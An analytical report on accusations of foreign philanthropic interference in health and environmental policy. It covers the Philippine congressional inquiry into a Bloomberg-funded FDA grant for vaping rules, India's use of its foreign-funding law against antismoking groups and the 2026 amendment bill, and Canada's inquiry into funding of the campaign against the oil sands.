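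Ariel Ronquillo had already told the committee that the FDA had broken no law. He was an assistant commissioner of the Civil Service Commission, which enforces standards for government employees. The FDA's charter allows it to accept grants from local and foreign sources, and the code of conduct makes an exception for humanitarian grants from international bodies. He added that the donor would have broken the law by interfering directly in writing the rules, but had not done so. His opinion was not a court ruling, though he had less at stake than the agency or its accusers.

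The committee adopted its report in August 2021. The Manila Bulletin's *House calls for tighter measures against foreign interference in local policy making* (2021) lists its main recommendations. The committee asked the state auditors to examine the grant and called for a ban on foreign private grants to agencies that lacked proper registration and disclosure. It also wanted the FDA and the health department to disclose their outside funding, and Congress to clarify what "foreign agent" and "political activity" meant in the 1979 law.

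Americans for Tax Reform told its readers that Bloomberg Philanthropies had violated Philippine law by failing to register as a foreign agent. But the committee's recommendation suggests that legislators thought the law needed clarifying before anyone could say whether it covered a philanthropic organization. If so, they had not established a clear breach.

The Senate passed its version of the vape bill in December 2021, and the bill later became law. How much the inquiry contributed is uncertain. The House voted three months before the committee adopted its report, so the report could not have influenced that vote, although the accusations had been public since October. The report may have mattered more in the Senate, where Americans for Tax Reform was citing it to argue for taking regulation of vaping away from the FDA. Domingo resigned in January 2022. He told Valderama, in *Emasculating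 the FDA* (2022), that the attacks came from all sides and that there seemed to be few allies, even within government.

### What the FDA should have disclosed

The grant was only partly undisclosed. Bloomberg Philanthropies published it, which is how Suansing found it. FDA regulations also require the agency to report its retained income, including donations, every year to the health secretary, the budget secretary and a congressional oversight committee. Domingo said government auditors had reviewed the grant and made no adverse findings.

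None of that does much to excuse the FDA's conduct in October. The consultation included vape sellers and users whom the rules would affect. They could reasonably expect the agency to tell them that an organization with a position on the subject had paid for part of the work. That organization, The Union, had recommended that low- and middle-income countries ban e-cigarettes and heated tobacco products altogether. Worse, an official gave a false answer to a direct question from a member of Congress.

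This complaint holds even if the grant did not affect the rules. A conflict of interest gives outsiders reason to doubt a decision before they know whether it was bad, and disclosure lets them judge for themselves. The FDA could have disclosed the grant, the agreement and the work plan at the start of its presentation. Savellano would probably still have attacked the agency, but he could not have accused officials of hiding something.

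Domingo pointed out that Bloomberg was not a company seeking the FDA's approval for a product. Representative Rodante Marcoleta wanted an assurance that Bloomberg had no business that competed with e-cigarettes, but he offered no evidence of one. Suansing claimed to have documents showing that the FDA had accepted grants from Coca-Cola and Nestlé while Congress was debating a tax on sweetened drinks. Domingo said he was not aware of any such grants. If she was right, they were more troubling than Bloomberg's, because both companies need the FDA to register their products. A disclosure rule for all outside funders would cover these cases too.

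The lawmakers and the FDA also disagreed about the agency's purpose. Rodriguez cited a 2003 tobacco law that commits the state to protecting health as well as workers and others with a stake in the industry. On that reading, the FDA should balance health and commerce, and taking money from one side compromises it. Rivera answered that a public health agency's advocacy "is really against tobacco". The FDA's charter supports her position because it requires the agency to protect the public's right to health. A regulator with that mission can share a goal with an antismoking donor without being corrupt, but officials who openly take a side have even more reason to disclose who is paying for their work.

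### Did the grant buy the rules?

Suansing and her allies also argued that the FDA had issued "predefined" policies in exchange for the money. Some evidence supports them. At the first hearing, the FDA disclosed that it had used much of the grant to hire staff who worked on guidelines for e-cigarettes, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Foreign NGO pushing for ban on cigarette alternatives funded drafting* (2021). Domingo described their work as research into how regulators abroad handled these products, supervised by permanent staff. Rivera, a permanent employee, said that she had helped to write the final draft. Even so, people who choose which foreign rules to compare can influence the final rules.

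The contents of the rules are harder to reconcile with the claim that the grant bought them. Congress had already ordered the FDA to regulate these products, and the health department had classed e-cigarettes as pharmaceutical products in 2014, two years before the grant. The rules also did not ban the products, which counts against the claim if The Union was paying for a ban. Rivera told the committee that three Philippine health groups had asked for a total ban and that the FDA had refused because existing law called for regulation. She acknowledged that the agency had used some of the groups' terms and concepts, but only where these matched the treaty and the positions of international organizations. Strict rules short of a ban might still have pleased the donor, but they would also have pleased the Congress that passed the 2020 law.

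Nograles said that new antitobacco rules tended to coincide with Bloomberg grants, and that the health department had received $192,000 around the time of its 2014 order. Rivera said that nobody outside the government had funded that order. The auditors could settle which of them was right about the money. Even if Nograles was, the grants may not have led to the rules, because an agency already planning new tobacco rules is the one most likely to apply for a tobacco-control grant and get it. To show that the grants influenced the rules, an investigator would need drafts that changed after the donor commented on them, or messages in which The Union asked for particular provisions. The committee's critics of the FDA cited no such drafts or messages.

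Rivera said that nothing in the agreement gave the donors control over policy, and Rodriguez replied that no giver would put such a thing in fine print. He was right that the absence of such a clause does not prove that a donor had no influence. But his argument applies equally to any grant to any agency, so it is not evidence that this grant bought influence.

In defending the FDA, Biazon described a more modest effect of the money. He said government policy was already against tobacco, and Bloomberg's funding had not changed it but "even strengthened it". The grant probably let a poorly funded office do more research than it could have done alone, and perhaps finish its rules sooner. That influence gave vape sellers who would have preferred a slow and understaffed regulator a reason to complain, but it was not bribery.

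Critics also objected to the rules for reasons unrelated to the grant. Joey Dulay, president of the Philippine E-Cigarette Industry Association, said that some provisions were almost impossible to comply with and would drive small sellers out of business, according to the Manila Bulletin (2020). He also asked why the government treated vaping more harshly than smoking, a question the FDA needed to answer regardless of who had paid its researchers.

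### Article 5.3 and the reply from health groups

Article 5.3 of the WHO treaty requires governments to protect tobacco-control policy from the commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry. Shahriar, Hasan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tobacco industry interference to undermine the development and implementation* that its guidelines call for governments to disclose their dealings with the industry and to register its lobbyists and affiliates. Article 5.3 singles out this industry because its companies lose sales when tobacco control works.

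The Philippines applied the article through a 2010 joint circular from the health department and the Civil Service Commission. Officials may deal with tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and must do so openly. They may not accept gifts or donations from the companies, hold a financial interest in them, or give them preferential treatment. Valderama found that nobody had filed a complaint under the circular in almost 12 years, despite what she considered apparent violations.

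Health groups used the treaty to defend the FDA. HealthJustice Philippines called the resolution a "misdirection" and noted that the treaty commits its members to the widest possible international cooperation. The treaty also asks governments to help channel funding to poorer countries' tobacco-control programs. Rodley Carza, a health department official, told Valderama that the lawmakers' attempt to cancel the 2010 circular was a sign of industry interference.

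These arguments give a regulator reasons to refuse money from Philip Morris and accept it from Bloomberg, but no reason to keep quiet about the Bloomberg money. Article 5.3 covers the tobacco industry and neither requires nor forbids disclosure of a charity's grant. HealthJustice thought it ironic that anyone would attack the FDA in the name of transparency, but it did not address the official's false answer in October. It would have had a stronger case if it had asked the agency to publish the agreement and then defended the agreement on its merits.

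Opponents also criticized the circular over a case from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the health department hesitated to use 373 respirators donated by the Lucio Tan group, a business with ties to tobacco, because of the ban on donations. The Civil Service Commission replied that hospitals could use them. Franklin Drilon, the Senate minority leader, who had no part in the House inquiry, told the health secretary that refusing the respirators was an overreach. The secretary said his department had distributed them in April 2021, seven months after the donation, but another health official told the House committee in June that they were still on their way to hospitals. A commissioner also argued that the circular was void because the commission had never authorized its chairman to sign it.

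Several of the lawmakers who accused the FDA had ties to the tobacco industry themselves. Valderama reports that some of them had gone on industry-sponsored trips to tobacco facilities in Europe. Villaruel describes pandemic donations, including respirators and protective equipment, from a foundation that handles much of Philip Morris's charitable giving in the country. The recipients included Rodriguez's city and places or organizations linked to Nograles, Marcoleta, Savellano and Suansing. The lawmakers had argued for months that a gift from an interested party must influence whoever receives it, and that argument applies to these gifts too. But anyone who thinks the grant did not prove that the FDA was bought should not treat a donation to a city as proof that its congressman sold his vote.

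The evidence that the industry wanted to discredit Bloomberg is stronger. In 2017 Reuters published internal Philip Morris documents, including a 2014 presentation on "anti-tobacco extremists" whom the company needed to oppose. According to Ulysses Dorotheo, who heads the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance, the targets included Bloomberg's foundation and his own group. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* (Amul, Tan and van der Eijk, 2020) analyzed 134 articles and found that companies in the region had tarnished the reputation of health organizations when governments resisted them. This evidence makes Dorotheo's description of the hearings as a "smokescreen" plausible, but it does not show that Philip Morris arranged them. Biazon admitted that he had no firsthand knowledge of how the companies operated in Congress. Philip Morris's Philippine affiliate,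 which controls more than 90 percent of the cigarette market, declined to comment while the bill was with the president.

The journalists who investigated these ties received funding from the same network as the FDA. The Union paid for Valderama's article on behalf of STOP, which also partly funded Villaruel's 2022 article, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported the 2021 article. All three articles disclose their funding at the end. Readers can take it into account and still check the claims, which people at the FDA's consultation could not do.

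### How "philanthro-colonialism" spread

Vaping websites abroad reported the FDA's admission soon after the October consultation. Vaping Post quoted Samrat Chowdhery, president of the International Network of Nicotine Consumer Organisations (INNCO), as saying that Bloomberg-backed groups were "co-opting tobacco policy through the sheer force of money".

In June 2021 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published an article by Michelle Minton on Bloomberg's "meddling" in developing countries. She drew on a leaked 128-page document about the work of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which mentioned efforts to introduce a smoke-free bill in the Philippines. *PH groups note US think tank article on foreign 'meddling'* reports that Dulay's association and the Nicotine Consumers Union of the Philippines promptly told Filipinos that her article should be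 a wake-up call. Anton Israel, the union's president, said the document proved that Bloomberg had funded agencies in exchange for policies. The passage the two groups quoted describes a plan to lobby for a bill, not a payment to an agency for issuing a rule.

After the House committee adopted its report, Americans for Tax Reform presented it as proof that Bloomberg had bought off the FDA, and accused him of "philanthro-colonialism", meaning gaining control over a country under cover of charity. Citizens Against Government Waste, an American group that campaigns against public spending, put the draft report on its website. Philippine groups cited an American think tank while American groups cited Philippine legislators, which made each side's claims look better supported than they were. Most of the evidence still consisted of the FDA grant and the leaked document.

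The Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates (CAPHRA) added a list of grants to Philippine organizations. In nicotine policy, harm reduction means moving smokers to less dangerous products instead of requiring them to quit nicotine. The Manila Bulletin's *Local anti-vaping groups also received millions of grant money from Bloomberg* reports that the list included at least eight grants to HealthJustice since 2010 and at least ten to another antismoking alliance since 2009. The list also included all three groups that had asked the FDA for a ban. This is useful to know because lawmakers who heard from several of these organizations might have thought they were independent of one another. Sharing a funder does not make them fronts, since CAPHRA did not show that Bloomberg had created them or dictated their positions. CAPHRA also alleged that Bloomberg and Bill Gates had hidden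 ties to drug companies that sell nicotine products, but the statements in the newspaper identified no shareholding or payment.

CAPHRA presented itself as a consumer rights group. Dorotheo traced a link from it to the tobacco industry: CAPHRA belongs to INNCO, INNCO had a grant from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and Philip Morris fully funded that foundation. This indirect link does not establish that Philip Morris wrote CAPHRA's paper. Americans for Tax Reform and the Competitive Enterprise Institute do not have to name their donors publicly, so they were demanding a degree of openness from a Philippine agency that they did not have to practice themselves.

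The charge of colonialism has some merit, leaving aside the claim that Bloomberg bought the FDA. He is a rich American whom no Filipino elected, and his grants support particular policies in countries whose own agencies are short of money. The Union recommended a ban for low- and middle-income countries, and it owes the people affected an explanation of why smokers there should have fewer choices than smokers in rich countries. Whether a ban would help or harm them depends largely on the scientific dispute over vaping.

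"Colonialism" also implies that Bloomberg controlled Philippine policy, which does not fit the record. The country had ratified the treaty years before the grant. The FDA applied for the money, and the government planned to pay more than twice as much toward the project as Bloomberg did. Congress later took vaping regulation away from the FDA, which a donor who could dictate policy would have been able to prevent. Bloomberg was also not the only powerful foreign interest involved, since the company that dominates the country's cigarette market is an affiliate of an American multinational.

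Americans for Tax Reform made the same charge about Armenia and Vietnam, and CAPHRA made it about Pakistan, Malaysia and Australia. For Armenia, Americans for Tax Reform noted that the health minister had acknowledged funding from the WHO, Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and that restrictive vaping laws were emerging. For Vietnam, it cited Bloomberg's collaboration with the government and a plan to prohibit e-cigarettes. It then said it was "near certain" that Bloomberg was using the same tactics in dozens of other countries. In each case it repeated Nograles's argument from coincidence, with less detail about the money than the Philippine hearings had produced. India's government went beyond hearings and used a law on foreign funding against tobacco-control groups.

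## India's foreign-funding law and its use against campaigners

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) requires organizations to get the home ministry's approval before accepting foreign donations. Between 2015 and 2017 the ministry used this power against Greenpeace India and several antismoking groups, including some funded by Michael Bloomberg's charity. Its officials complained, as Philippine lawmakers later did, that foreigners were paying to change national policy. Unlike the Philippine committee, which could only hold hearings and make recommendations, the ministry could stop the money without first convincing anyone outside the government.

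### How the law works

Under the original law of 1976, a group's registration never expired. The 2010 Act that replaced it introduced certificates that groups must renew every five years (Sriram, 2026, *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026*). A group without a certificate can ask for "prior permission" to take money from one named source for one purpose. Groups with either a certificate or prior permission must account for the money to the government.

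The ministry can cancel a certificate if the holder has made a false statement, broken the rules, or done nothing useful in its field for two years. It can also cancel one if it thinks the public interest requires it, which gives officials wide discretion. It can suspend a certificate while it considers cancelling it. A group facing cancellation has a right to be heard and can appeal to a high court, but the Act provides neither a hearing nor an appeal if the ministry declines to renew a certificate.

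In 2020 Parliament barred groups from passing foreign donations on to other groups. This made it harder for a large organization to divide a foundation's grant among small local groups, a common arrangement in health campaigns. The same amendments let a group surrender its certificate if the government agrees.

Under new rules from June 2026, groups must choose their activities from a list of 105 permitted purposes and name the states where they will work, according to Sriram (2026) in *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*. They need approval to change either. To renew their registration, they must show that they spent at least 1 million rupees of foreign money over the previous two financial years. Groups with foreigners in senior positions generally cannot register unless those foreigners are of Indian origin. Sriram questions whether the ministry had authority to impose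 some of these conditions without a new act of Parliament.

The ministry's website listed 14,449 active certificates in 2026, along with 22,498 cancelled and 15,212 expired ones. A 2017 list of 832 cancellations included the University of Delhi and the Indian Council of Medical Research. According to ministry sources cited in Ahuja's *Foreign bug*, the organizations on that list had failed to file their annual returns. Critics can therefore easily mistake the totals for a count of silenced opponents. Showing that the ministry was punishing campaigners requires looking at its reasons in particular cases.

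### Greenpeace India and the cost of protest

Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government tightened its scrutiny of nonprofits after taking office in 2014. In a leaked report that year, the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, blamed foreign-funded campaigns against mines, power plants and other projects for slowing economic growth.

Such a loss is hard to estimate because it depends on what would have happened without the foreign money. Villagers who stood to lose their land to a coal mine might have fought it anyway. An estimate that counts only lost output also leaves out any damage the delay prevented.

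Greenpeace India won a court case after the ministry blocked its money from abroad, but in 2015 the ministry suspended the registration that the group needed to receive foreign funds. Kalra (2017) reports in *Bloomberg charity scrutinized by India for anti-tobacco funding, lobbying* that the ministry also put the Ford Foundation, a large American donor, on a watch list, and that the United States criticized the crackdown.

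### The secret note on Bloomberg's charity

On June 3, 2016, the home ministry's intelligence wing completed a three-page note on Bloomberg Philanthropies, marked it "SECRET" and sent it to senior officials, including some in Modi's office. Kalra, a Reuters reporter, revealed the note the following year. The intelligence wing conceded that the charity's stated aim of freeing India from tobacco "cannot be faulted", but objected to foreigners paying for lobbying "against an established economic activity", which brought governments nearly $5 billion a year in revenue. It also warned of economic harm to 35 million people.

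The note's main example was the health warning on cigarette packs. A parliamentary panel had recommended that the warning cover 50 percent of the pack, but the health ministry wanted 85 percent, and the Supreme Court ordered manufacturers to follow the ministry's rules. The note credited Bloomberg's charity with the larger warnings and called them the first stage of a three-part campaign, but did not explain how the charity had lobbied for them.

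Foreign funders had at least one possible way to influence the tobacco warnings. *The Tobacco War* (Mishra, 2017) reports that the Voluntary Health Association of India had representatives on the expert committee that considered the warnings, and that its Assam affiliate received Bloomberg money. But the health ministry was free to reject the committee's advice. Representatives of the tobacco lobby had also met Dilip Gandhi, who led the panel that wanted smaller warnings and later said that no Indian study had established that tobacco causes cancer.

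The note included a chart of money passing from Bloomberg Philanthropies through the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids to five registered Indian groups, including the Institute of Public Health in Bengaluru. In October 2016 the ministry refused to renew the institute's certificate, and a senior official told Kalra that the note was one of the reasons. The institute learned only that the decision was based on a "field agency report". It repeatedly asked for reasons but received none, and in January 2017 it said it was "forced to believe" that industry interests might have been involved.

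By August 2017 the ministry had also turned down the voluntary health associations of Assam, Rajasthan and Karnataka. A senior official defended these decisions in a report from The Hindu, reprinted on a blog as *For 'lobbying' violating FCRA norms* (2017). He argued that lobbying was a commercial activity and should be done by companies, not by tax-exempt charities with foreign money. His argument would let a cigarette manufacturer lobby against health warnings but stop a charity with a Bloomberg grant from supporting them.

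### The Public Health Foundation of India

The Public Health Foundation of India (PHFI), the ministry's largest target in tobacco control, had close ties to the government. It began in 2006 as a public-private partnership with seed money from the health ministry, and the country's top health official sat on its governing board. It trained health workers, ran institutes of public health, and helped with national programs on immunization and AIDS. Modi had supported its institute in Gujarat when he led that state.

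Most of PHFI's money came from abroad. *Nonprofit Quarterly* (2017), citing the *New York Times*, reported that it received more than $30 million in grants in the year to March 2016. *The Hindu* reported that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation gave it 1.83 billion rupees between 2010 and 2015.

The home ministry renewed PHFI's registration in August 2016 and revoked it on April 10, 2017. According to Ahuja, the order cited seven main violations. The ministry alleged that PHFI had diverted 430 million rupees of research money to antitobacco lobbying between 2009 and 2013, sent 220 million rupees abroad, and paid an international media house 107.5 million rupees for an "unknown purpose". The ministry also alleged that PHFI had 2.23 billion rupees more in its bank accounts than it had declared.

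PHFI replied that the 430 million rupees had been for a project to strengthen the national AIDS program, and that India's central bank had allowed it to pay experts and organizations abroad. It said that raising awareness of tobacco control and talking to legislators and journalists was not lobbying. Its chairman, N.R. Narayana Murthy, a founder of the software company Infosys, said that PHFI had cleared up the questions about its financial reporting.

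If PHFI hid money from the ministry, that was a serious breach, whatever the merits of its tobacco work. Intelligence officials insisted that their case was watertight, but PHFI's president, K. Srinath Reddy, said the ministry had not asked for an explanation before issuing the order and had raised several of its questions only afterward.

The lobbying charge is weaker, because the home ministry was apparently punishing PHFI for work that another part of the government had asked it to do. The Hindu reported that PHFI had done the tobacco work in partnership with the health ministry. Reddy had also helped negotiate the WHO tobacco treaty for India in 2003, and the government appointed him as a negotiator again for a conference on the treaty in 2016. Murthy complained that the home ministry had not consulted the health ministry before acting.

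PHFI gave the ministry hundreds of pages of documents. In 2018 it regained limited access to foreign funds, but had to ask permission before accepting each contribution. Scroll.in reported that the home ministry explained the decision by saying that the health ministry had put 650 million rupees into setting up public health institutes and that PHFI was running five of them. According to The Wire, the home ministry never told PHFI why it had suspended the registration. The 2017 order had listed charges, but PHFI did not learn which of them, if any, the ministry still believed. According to the news agency PTI, a minister later told Parliament that PHFI had regained its registration since November 2021.

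### Sovereignty and selective enforcement

The government's argument about sovereignty is reasonable in principle. Indians elect their legislators, and a foreign donor who pays for campaigns in India does not have to live with the results. Bhandari (2026), in *FCRA changes improve transparency but add costs for civil society groups*, writes that security officials are concerned that foreign-funded groups could gather information during fieldwork, gain access to decision-makers, or shape public opinion. He says such misuse may occur but does not claim that it is occurring.

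These risks justify disclosure, and the antismoking groups were already subject to it. They had registered with the home ministry, which knew enough about their grants to chart them. The accusation of undeclared lobbying was therefore more about how the groups used the money than where it came from. A charity that registered to run educational programs but spent its grants on changing the law might well have misled the home ministry. But the home ministry needed to say what counted as lobbying, especially when the health ministry was inviting the same groups to advise it. Sanjay Seth, who campaigned with people harmed by tobacco, told Scroll.in that his colleagues had to deal with the government on any social issue.

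The government maintains that the Act restricts only "a narrow, defined set" of foreign-funded activities (Press Information Bureau, 2026). The 2026 rules move somewhat closer to that description. Bhandari welcomes their list of permitted advocacy and research because it makes the law less vague. Groups can now check the list before applying for a grant, although the ministry decides which purposes are on it.

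The groups have a good case that the government applies its principle unevenly. The Wire reported that in 2018 Parliament exempted political parties from scrutiny of foreign funds they had received as far back as 1976. Parties have far more direct power over legislation than a health charity in Bengaluru does, so if foreign money threatens India's independence, it is hard to see why parties should face less scrutiny.

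Foreign tobacco companies have influenced Indian policy too. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* (Yadav and Glantz, 2022) uses the industry's internal documents to trace its campaign against a proposed advertising ban. British American Tobacco in London and Philip Morris helped their Indian affiliates create a lobbying organization, the Tobacco Institute of India. British American Tobacco's London staff drafted some of the institute's submissions to a parliamentary committee. The health ministry had a bill ready in 1994, but Parliament did not pass a comprehensive law until 2003. (Yadav worked for The Union, a partner in Bloomberg's tobacco program, but readers can check the documents.) The FCRA regulates donations, so it does little about foreign companies that lobby through businesses they partly own.

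One of those affiliates was ITC, India's largest cigarette company. The state has a stake in it through the Life Insurance Corporation of India, a government-controlled insurer. The government therefore had an interest in cigarette sales as an investor as well as a tax collector. In 2017 the Bombay High Court was hearing a lawsuit from campaigners who wanted public money out of ITC and other tobacco companies. The stake is a reason to examine the government's motives, but no evidence connects it to the decisions about the antismoking groups. The home ministry openly cited tax revenue in its note, which is a simpler explanation.

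Some health experts suspected that the industry had prompted the investigations. According to The Wire's *Stop Interfering in Tobacco Control Efforts, Leading Hospital Tells Home Ministry*, the academic director of the Tata Memorial Centre, a leading cancer hospital in Mumbai, asked the government to find out whether it had. The 2014 Philip Morris presentation that named Bloomberg's foundation as an opponent also listed 12 Indian organizations, including the Institute of Public Health, and showed Reddy's photograph circled in red.

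The Federation of All India Farmer Associations, a tobacco growers' group founded in 2015, campaigned against "foreign-funded" antismoking lobbies on billboards and auto-rickshaws. It had named Bloomberg's charity and PHFI in a court petition. After PHFI lost its registration, the federation put up a billboard outside the health ministry thanking the government. Health campaigners wondered how poor farmers could afford so much advertising, and one consumer advocate said the industry used farmers as its public face. The federation's general secretary, who grew tobacco on 40 acres, told Mishra that farmers paid for its work. The expensive advertising is a good reason to ask for the federation's accounts, but it does not prove that the federation is a front group.

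An official told Kalra that the ministry had not investigated Bloomberg's charity at the industry's request. The note repeated some of the industry's arguments, but officials worried about farmers and tax revenue could have reached them on their own. The government was also pursuing environmental groups that had nothing to do with tobacco. Other observers suspected that PHFI suffered because of its Gates money or because Reddy seemed close to the previous government. The evidence shows that the tobacco industry benefited from the crackdown, but not that the industry started it.

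The uneven treatment of Bloomberg's grantees is easier to document. The Socio Economic and Educational Development Society (SEEDS), which also had Bloomberg money for tobacco control, was still registered in late 2018 and was helping the governments of Bihar and Jharkhand with the national antismoking program. The ministry may have had good reasons to treat it differently from the Institute of Public Health, but it did not give the institute its reasons, so neither the institute nor the public could judge them.

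### Paperwork, lawsuits and lost jobs

Critics who attack a campaign over its donors usually have to persuade voters or legislators that the funding discredits it. In India, the home ministry could weaken a campaign without the public ever hearing the accusation. The Institute of Public Health, for example, lost its foreign funding ten months before Reuters disclosed the secret note about its donor.

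The ministry's order also harmed PHFI's work beyond tobacco. It froze the organization's bank accounts, and Reddy said it put courses for several hundred students at risk. An organization that loses its registration loses all its foreign grants, even if only a small one paid for an antismoking project.

Organizations with influential supporters could ask them for help. Murthy wrote to Modi in July 2017, and health professionals abroad wrote as well. The Institute of Public Health went to court, but The Wire reported in 2018 that its case was moving slowly. Smaller organizations suspended their tobacco work and cut the related jobs. They had less money to survive a long dispute, and dropping tobacco may have seemed the safest way to protect their other projects.

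In November 2018 S.K. Arora, Delhi's tobacco control chief, barred groups with foreign or Bloomberg funding from any activity without the city's approval. Arora, who had won a WHO award that year for his antismoking work, said that SEEDS had failed for seven months to supply details of its project and funding, and that he wanted transparency so that nobody could question good work. SEEDS publicly disputed this, saying that it had submitted details of its planned activities in April and that the city had misplaced them. It sent strongly worded letters and called the order defamatory. Within weeks the city transferred Arora, and his successor reversed the order without giving a reason.

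SEEDS got what it wanted, but Arora had a point. The group told the city that its contract with Bloomberg might keep it from sharing some funding details immediately. An organization that wants to help run a government program should not accept a grant on those terms, because secrecy makes even a harmless grant look suspicious.

Bloomberg Philanthropies has also paid for research on Indian tobacco policy by staff of Vital Strategies, which signed the Philippine grant. One such study, *Analysing India’s Unique Subnational WHO-FCTC Article 5.3 Policies* by Kapoor, Bhojani and colleagues, has a co-author from the Institute of Public Health. Such research keeps Indian experts involved but cannot replace a local group's budget for staff and offices.

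### The 2026 bill

A group can avoid the FCRA's restrictions on future funding by raising all its money in India. But a bill that the government introduced in March 2026 would put the property it already has at risk. The bill would create an authority to take over whatever a group had acquired with foreign donations if its certificate lapsed or the ministry refused to renew it. The authority would return the property if the group regained its certificate in time. Otherwise it could transfer the property to a government department, or sell it and give the proceeds to the treasury.

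Sriram gives the example of a hospital that a charity built with foreign donations and now runs on Indian ones. If the charity had let its certificate expire because it no longer needed foreign money, it could lose the hospital. Even if Indian donors had paid for part of the building, the authority would take all of it, and the charity would have to apply to get back any part it could show they had funded.

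Keeping the certificate would also be hard. Suppose a group used foreign money to build a village library that costs 400,000 rupees a year to run. Over two years it would spend 800,000 rupees, less than the 1 million the new rules require for renewal. The group would have to find more foreign money than the library needed or risk losing the building. Sriram points out that this is an odd result for a law meant to control foreign funding.

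Sanjay Jaiswal, a member of Modi's party who chairs the parliamentary committee on the bill, has defended it by saying that the 2010 Act already let officials take over assets, according to PTI's *FCRA Amendment Bill Has Similar Provisions Like UPA-Era Law* (2026). He is right about groups that surrender their certificates or have them cancelled. But the bill extends the power to groups whose certificates are not renewed, including those the ministry refuses to renew, and the Act would still give these groups no right to a hearing or an appeal. Most of the antismoking groups that lost their certificates in 2016 and 2017 had not had them renewed. The bill would, however, cut the maximum prison sentence for breaking the law from five years to one.

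When the government introduced the bill, opposition members objected that it gave officials too much control over property and could lead to selective enforcement, according to The Indian Express' *FCRA Amendment Bill introduced in Lok Sabha, Opposition calls it ‘draconian’, ‘dangerous’* (2026). One called it "dangerous", and Nityanand Rai, the junior home minister, replied that it was dangerous to people who abused foreign money for personal gain or used it to force religious conversions. Nair (2026), in *JPC likely to submit FCRA Bill report during Winter Session*, reports that Christian groups want the government to withdraw the bill, while organizations linked to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist movement close to the ruling party, want it strengthened.

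The committee heard from churches and Hindu organizations in October. In November, P. Wilson, an opposition member, listed 12 submissions the committee had received since September and said that several of the groups that sent them had been given no acknowledgment or chance to testify, according to Rediff's *Opposition raises transparency concerns over FCRA Bill panel* (2026). Jaiswal accused the opposition of trying to delay the bill. Nair reported that the committee might submit its findings during Parliament's winter session.

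## Canada's inquiries into foreign money against the oil sands

Alberta's oil sands are deposits of heavy oil mixed with sand, clay and water, and producers depend on pipelines to get the oil out of the province. From 2008, American foundations and environmental groups helped plan and pay for a campaign to block those pipelines. Canadian politicians called this foreign interference, and in 2019 Alberta's government appointed Steve Allan, a Calgary accountant, to lead a public inquiry. Unlike India's home ministry, Allan had no power to stop the money. He concluded in 2021 that the campaign existed, that the groups in it had received significant foreign money, and that nobody had done anything wrong.

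### The Tar Sands Campaign

Canadian environmentalists were working on the oil sands before the American campaign began. In the mid-1990s the Pembina Institute, an Alberta environmental group, began negotiating improvements with oil sands companies, one project at a time. When the industry boomed around 2000, the institute could no longer keep up and turned to publicity. American groups took more interest in 2006, after Alberta exhibited a 180-tonne mining truck on the National Mall in Washington. A campaigner at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large American environmental group, later recalled feeling that the province had brought the fight to them. The Alberta Public Inquiry into Anti-Alberta Energy Campaigns (2021) recounts this history and reproduces two planning documents from 2008.

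The first document is a July slide presentation sponsored by Pembina, the NRDC, the American group Corporate Ethics International, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation. The second is a more detailed strategy paper that Michael Marx of Corporate Ethics International wrote in October. The campaign would first change the public debate, then win a moratorium on expansion, and eventually help bring about a "new energy paradigm".

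Marx wanted to stop or limit new pipelines and refineries so the oil could not reach world markets. Local opponents would pressure elected officials, First Nations (Indigenous communities with distinct legal rights) would challenge pipelines across their traditional territories, and lawyers would contest environmental approvals if those efforts failed. He also wanted stricter rules on water, toxic waste and land, partly to make the oil more expensive to produce. To reduce future demand, campaigners would persuade large fuel buyers to support laws that penalized high-carbon fuels. The documents singled out Northern Gateway, Enbridge's proposed pipeline to the Pacific coast of British Columbia.

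Marx wrote that environmental groups generally preferred a loose network, but that the foundations investing the most had "a vested interest in exercising some control over the process". As a compromise, he proposed that the groups set strategy and funding priorities together, under a steering committee with coordinators in both countries. The coordination center would need some authority to send money quickly to urgent campaigns, and would "remain invisible to the outside".

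That last phrase is the best evidence for the critics' suspicions, because it shows an intention to hide who was coordinating the campaign. It is less clear how closely the groups followed the plan. Allan could not determine who Marx wrote it for, and he found neither a later version nor the budget meant to go with it. He found that groups had used many of its tactics, but saw no sign that one independent body controlled them all. There was certainly some central coordination. In 2011 the Tides Foundation, an American organization that passes on other donors' money, gave Corporate Ethics International $380,000 for coordination, meetings and advertising connected with the campaign.

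Outsiders could find out about the organizers' funding more easily than about their coordination. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund put its name and that of its program officer, Michael Northrop, on the July presentation, and Allan's staff found both documents by searching the internet. In 2013 Marlo Raynolds, who had run Pembina until the previous year, published an account of how it had attracted the attention of large North American funders. He wrote that Pembina had often encouraged other people to tell its story without crediting it. The environmental groups never denied taking foreign money to oppose the expansion of the oil sands, according to CTV News' *Alberta inquiry finds no wrongdoing in anti-oilsands campaign despite foreign funds* (2021).

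### From Krause's research to Kenney's promise

Vivian Krause, a freelance writer, collected documents on American foundations' grants to Canadian environmental groups. Allan's inquiry used them as a starting point. Deloitte, the inquiry's accountants, independently reviewed her sources and many others, and found more organizations than she had. She was right that the money existed and that much of it came from a few large foundations. It is harder to show that the grants were part of a single plot. Allan quotes a commentator who said Krause and her political allies were wrong to think "that it's one campaign" when there were dozens.

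The accusation had reached the federal government by 2012, when Joe Oliver, the natural resources minister, published an open letter attacking environmental groups with foreign funding. Federal auditors then examined charities' political activities. The revenue minister suspended the remaining audits in May 2017, and in July 2018 an Ontario court struck down the limits on political activities that the audits enforced. The audits were a poor test of Oliver's complaint. The limits applied wherever a charity's money came from, so a breach would not have shown foreign control. Canadian law allows charities to accept foreign donations if, according to the law firm Miller Thomson, they spend the money on their own charitable work and it has no connection with crime or terrorism.

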